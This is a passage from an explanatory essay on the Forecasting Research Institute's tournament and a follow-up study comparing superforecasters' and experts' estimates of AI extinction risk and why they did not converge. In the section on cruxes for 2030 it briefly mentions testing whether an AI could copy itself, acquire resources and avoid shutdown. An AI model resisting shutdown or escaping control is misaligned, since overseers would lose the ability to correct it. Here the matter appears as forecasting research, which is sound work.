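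A commenter on the tournament's results raised another problem before most of these answers were in. Forecasts of slow progress tend to be proved wrong sooner than forecasts of fast progress. If one person expects an Olympiad gold by 2028 and another doesn't expect it before 2035, a medal at any time before 2035 proves the second person wrong, while the first can't be proved wrong until 2028 has passed. An early check will therefore find more errors among people who expected slow progress. This matters for the Olympiad question, which asked for a year, but less for the other three, where a forecast score could have turned out too low as easily as too high.

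### Why faster progress doesn't settle the risk

Suppose the superforecasters accepted that they had been badly wrong about the pace of AI. Their own answers indicate how far this would move them. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because only some participants took the survey.)

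Even assuming that human-level AI arrives, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption. Part of the rise in the superforecasters' estimate may be an artefact, because the survey's question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. Their low estimate therefore comes less from doubting that human-level AI will arrive than from believing that people would probably survive it, which scores on MATH or MMLU don't test.

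One can reply that the superforecasters gave this 1% in 2022, based on the same picture of AI that led them to underestimate AI systems' scores. People who have repeatedly underestimated what AI systems can do may also be underestimating the harm human-level systems could do to us. The superforecasters therefore have good reason to reconsider the 1%, but their past errors don't show how much they should raise it.

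Karger gave another reason for caution in his 2024 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. FRI had found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made very similar short-range forecasts. If both expected much the same by 2025, events up to then could do little to show which was right about extinction. The experts beat the superforecasters on AI progress, but both groups included worried and unworried people, so this result doesn't directly show whether the worried or the unworried were more accurate.

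The groups also didn't differ much on what AI would be able to do in later decades. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. According to Karger, the groups disagreed more about whether governments would intervene, how much the economy would grow, and whether the technology would be dangerous.

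### Forecasts since the tournament

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened, including predictions from FRI's AI forecasting panel, of which he is a member. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel predicted. AI had already solved 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

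Superforecasters also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by that July.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), written after conversations with FRI staff, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. In September OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them. The AI forecasters' mistake suggests that matching the best humans on ordinary questions doesn't remove the bias on questions about AI.

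This is a stronger case against the superforecasters than the XPT's four questions alone, because they had several years to correct themselves and their forecasts were still too low. However, most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. That fits the superforecasters' view that AI could become very capable without quickly transforming the economy, but it is only weak support, because many people who expect a transformation don't expect it until later.

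### Whom to trust, and what 2030 will add

Karger declined to choose between the groups. He told Rodriguez that superforecasters are a sensible choice if the future resembles the ordinary times in which they proved their accuracy, and that frontier experts are a better one if AI is changing the world too fast for outsiders to follow. He also warned against picking a figure between the two medians, because the true figure may not lie there. People may be unable to distinguish 1% from one in a million, in which case both medians could be far too high. He recommended testing a decision with each group's number to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the decision-maker should be unsure of it.

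A year before the results came out, he correctly predicted that they would be muddled, with experts perhaps ahead on AI. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of answers to reveal who was right about the long run. One reason is that the early part of an exponential curve looks like a flat line, so people who disagree completely about 2060 can agree about next year.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including questions on labor force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services. These questions are closer than benchmark scores to the groups' underlying disagreement about what AI will do to the world. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction from people who forecast well two or three years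 ahead.

One tournament question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

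## Who took part and why the two groups did not converge

Past accuracy is not yet enough to judge whether the experts or the superforecasters are more reliable, so it matters who was in each group. The AI experts' median of 3% would be stronger evidence if it represented AI experts in general than if it represented only those willing to spend four months debating existential risks.

### How FRI found its experts

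Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on existential risk in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. The 3% figure therefore comes from at most 32 people. FRI wrote to university departments, company research labs and organisations that study existential risk, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two independent analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

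Many experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

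Self-selection could raise the experts' median even if every expert answered honestly. Suppose a fifth of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more and are four times as likely as their colleagues to volunteer for a tournament about it. They would make up half of the volunteers, so the volunteers' median estimate would fall at the edge of the worried group's range, far above the median for all researchers. FRI cautions in the tournament's full report that the participants don't represent the experts in their fields.

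It isn't clear how large this effect was. The 2023 survey of AI researchers recruited more widely, and its median of 5% is no lower than the XPT's 3%. But the survey covered a wider outcome, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer it. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are also more likely to join the field, so agreement within it is weaker evidence for the risk than it seems, though it isn't evidence that its members are wrong. Superforecasters were selected too, for their accuracy on short-range questions, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy.

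About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. One reader suggested that joining a forecasting contest is more unusual for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may have been especially open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. A participant replied that he stayed because he had made a commitment, wanted to see more forecasting and wanted the money. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the influence of personality as a question for future research.

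The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of the tournament's 2023 report with a later journal article, the evaluation summary questioned how experts were chosen and dropouts handled, and criticised the confidence intervals for not properly capturing the uncertainty.

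If the less worried experts dropped out sooner, the median forecast of those who stayed would rise without anyone changing their mind. FRI kept dropouts' forecasts in some analyses, which limits this problem. The intervals may also be too narrow, because people who have argued in the same team for weeks influence one another, so 32 such experts provide less independent information than 32 strangers would.

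### Doubts about the superforecasters

Some participants doubted that everyone counted as a superforecaster was one. One said he believed FRI had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't. He added that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member held that humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw forecasts that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and an estimate that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

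These accounts come from a few people who saw only part of the tournament, and a few absurd answers would hardly affect a median. If five of the 89 superforecasters gave absurdly low answers, removing them would move the median only two or three places along the ranked list. It would matter more if FRI had applied a loose standard to the whole group, since readers defer to superforecasters because of their track record. But neither group was a random crowd, as both later proved far more accurate than the public on short-range questions.

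### A debate spread over 59 questions

Peter McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster, partly blamed the format for the lack of convergence. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought the discussion had largely stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more of the 59. He would have preferred to discuss a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different expectations about how powerful it would become this century. He couldn't get participants who thought recent progress was hype to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

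McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A participant with the opposite view of AI risk complained that most people on McCluskey's side had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with substantial criticism of their position. Both could be right about the people they met, since the tournament had only 32 AI experts across its teams and about half of all experts left.

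One biology expert thought a biological catastrophe was more likely than the superforecasters did, but couldn't convince them, partly because the tournament restricted the sharing of dangerous information. On AI, the same expert went along with everyone else's predictions.

Another participant blamed the fatigue on the schedule, because experts and superforecasters began exchanging views only after months of work, when they no longer had to post. He considered this a less important cause than bias on both sides, and he wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Damien Laird wanted to set up calls, rather than rely on comment threads, so that participants could examine one another's assumptions.

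After the first stage, participants could learn who had made which forecast, and people find it harder to abandon a position they have taken in public. In a passage that *Deep Analysis* quotes from the journal article, FRI's researchers concede that allowing this may have been a mistake and suggest anonymous judgements at every stage next time.

### What miscalibration and worldview each predict

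A better tournament format would help the groups converge only if they disagreed because they hadn't properly heard each other. But one group may have been poorly calibrated, or the groups may have had different worldviews, meaning general expectations about how fast the world changes, how well societies cope with danger and which arguments deserve trust.

If the experts simply inflated small probabilities, they should have done so on every subject and over every period. If they knew something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, the gap should have been confined to AI. If the groups had different worldviews, they could agree about the next few years, for which both can extrapolate from the present, and still disagree about later decades.

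The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament. The gap in percentage points is by far the largest for AI, but the relative gap is almost as large for nuclear war. Nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%, while AI experts' 3% for AI is 7.9 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. This suggests that something broader than knowledge of AI separated the groups. It could be a habit of overestimating small risks, a belief that civilisation is fragile, or a tendency for worried people to go into every field concerned with catastrophe.

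The most and least worried participants made similar short-range forecasts, which is some evidence against inflated risk estimates. But too few of those forecasts have resolved to test estimates of very small probabilities.

### The follow-up study

FRI then ran a smaller study, partly to test whether better discussion would bring the sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants worked on the question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. FRI chose the sceptics from XPT participants who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI found the concerned participants, whom it expected to put the risk above 10%, through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective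 altruism community.

The new format dealt with many of the complaints about the XPT. Participants discussed only AI. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned experts on AI risk from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

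The main question was about existential catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, leaves fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The "severe harm" rows below cover AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or a very large drop in wellbeing. All figures are medians.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
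|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

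The debate itself explains little of the slight narrowing between the two groups' estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited policy responses to AI, which was attracting much more attention after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median estimate rose, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar lists, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. A reader noticed one exception, which was that the sceptics' summary of the case for concern left out the concerned side's argument that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics' own list began with a similar argument about the opposite outcome, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

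Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics, however, argued that many important tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. This partly supports McCluskey's guess, since the groups agreed that very capable AI was coming but disagreed about how much power it would soon have in the world.

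The answers about later centuries seem to reflect a difference in worldview and are hard to explain as inflation of small risks. The sceptics gave severe harm a higher probability than the concerned group did for every period after 2100. The expectation that harm would already have happened can't fully explain the concerned group's low figures, because its median probability of no severe harm in the next thousand years was 60%. The concerned group seems to think that the danger will mostly be over once people have survived the arrival of superhuman AI, whereas the sceptics expect it to build up slowly.

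### What the best question for 2030 could settle

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change participants' estimates of the risk. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected quick forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

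The figure is small partly because of arithmetic, so it does not necessarily mean that the years to 2030 will reveal almost nothing. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people on opposite sides agree on those likelihoods, and the more worried one would stay more worried whatever the answer, the expected gap between them after the answer equals the gap today.

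For example, suppose both opponents give a question a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower the concerned person's estimate from 25% to 6.2% and raise the sceptic's from 1% to 3.37%. A no would move them to 29.7% and 0.41%. (Rosenberg and colleagues use these figures to illustrate two separate questions.) A yes would shrink the gap from 24 points to less than 3, while a no would widen it to more than 29. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average gap is still 24 points. A question can therefore seem useless by this measure even though one of its answers could bring the opponents close together.

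A second measure is how much the answer to a question would change each person's estimate. By this measure, at least half of each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which is still modest. Sceptics also can't expect their estimates to change much without contradicting themselves. Someone at 0.1% can give themselves at most a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because a higher chance would already put their estimate above 0.1%.

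Opponents can also draw different conclusions from the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Some thought such growth would suggest that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would make dangerous AI more likely. The concerned group would worry much less if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, became much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates.

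FRI chose these participants because they disagreed, which limits what their failure to converge can show. In comments on the study, a participant wrote that failing to convince sceptics chosen for their doubts is much weaker evidence than failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics replied that the result is still somewhat informative, because deeper study could have exposed flaws in the sceptics' early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points.

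The objection applies more strongly to the concerned group. The sceptics' starting median of 0.10% wasn't very far below the 0.38% median of all superforecasters in the XPT, but the concerned group's 25% was about eight times the AI experts' median of 3%. An AI expert who answered 3% would have fitted neither group. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people with intermediate views respond to a long debate.

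### Confirming evidence and different priors

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that the two groups did not converge because people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon embarrass them. They think the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities methodically as evidence comes in. In support, they point out that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

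But Bayesians can also fail to converge if they start from different priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence. Suppose both sides agree that an argument triples the odds of catastrophe. A sceptic then moves from 0.1% to 0.3% and a concerned person from 25% to 50%. Both responded to the argument in the same way, but the gap between them grew from about 25 percentage points to about 50. Strong proponents of AI risk made ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones, which also fits a sincere belief that little will happen until AI surpasses humans and a great deal will happen afterwards.

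The explanation could apply to the sceptics too. If they are wrong about extinction, nobody will be left to criticise them, whereas the concerned forecasters could still be embarrassed in 2100 if humanity survives. How extreme a forecast looks also depends on the scale. In percentage points, 30% is further from the experts' 3% than 0.1% is, by 27 points to 2.9. In odds, 0.1% is further away, at about 31 times lower, while 30% is about 14 times higher.

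There are still reasons to suspect more bias on the concerned side. One reader argued that people working on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. That probably understates what superforecasters have at stake, since they have a reputation to protect for not getting carried away by dramatic stories. In the follow-up study, the sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned participants, so they don't seem to have been avoiding contrary evidence, though people can read a lot and still give more weight to the parts they agree with.

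Some of the follow-up study's results suggest that the remaining disagreement may be partly ideological, in the sense that people hold their beliefs out of loyalty and resist evidence against them. For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people trust their peers to notice important new evidence, but they couldn't rule out that people wanted to fit in.

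Most of the disagreement is better described as "different priors". Both groups generalised from history. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI would change their estimates, and many of them took the risk seriously. One considered 1% a high risk. Another thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

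The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many steps. One reader, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, warned against calling this a general difference in worldview without knowing whether the same people argue this way about other subjects. If they trust long arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that people who expect the future to break with the past have to rely on theory, because the historical record is against them. The first reader agreed that this probably explains the difference, but pointed out that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

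The sceptics also rely on some theory when they say that killing everyone would remain hard for an AI far more capable than people, because nobody has observed this. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to know whether the difference over long arguments also appears in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts. If the concerned dismissed equally long arguments on other subjects, "ideology" would be a fairer name for their side of the disagreement.
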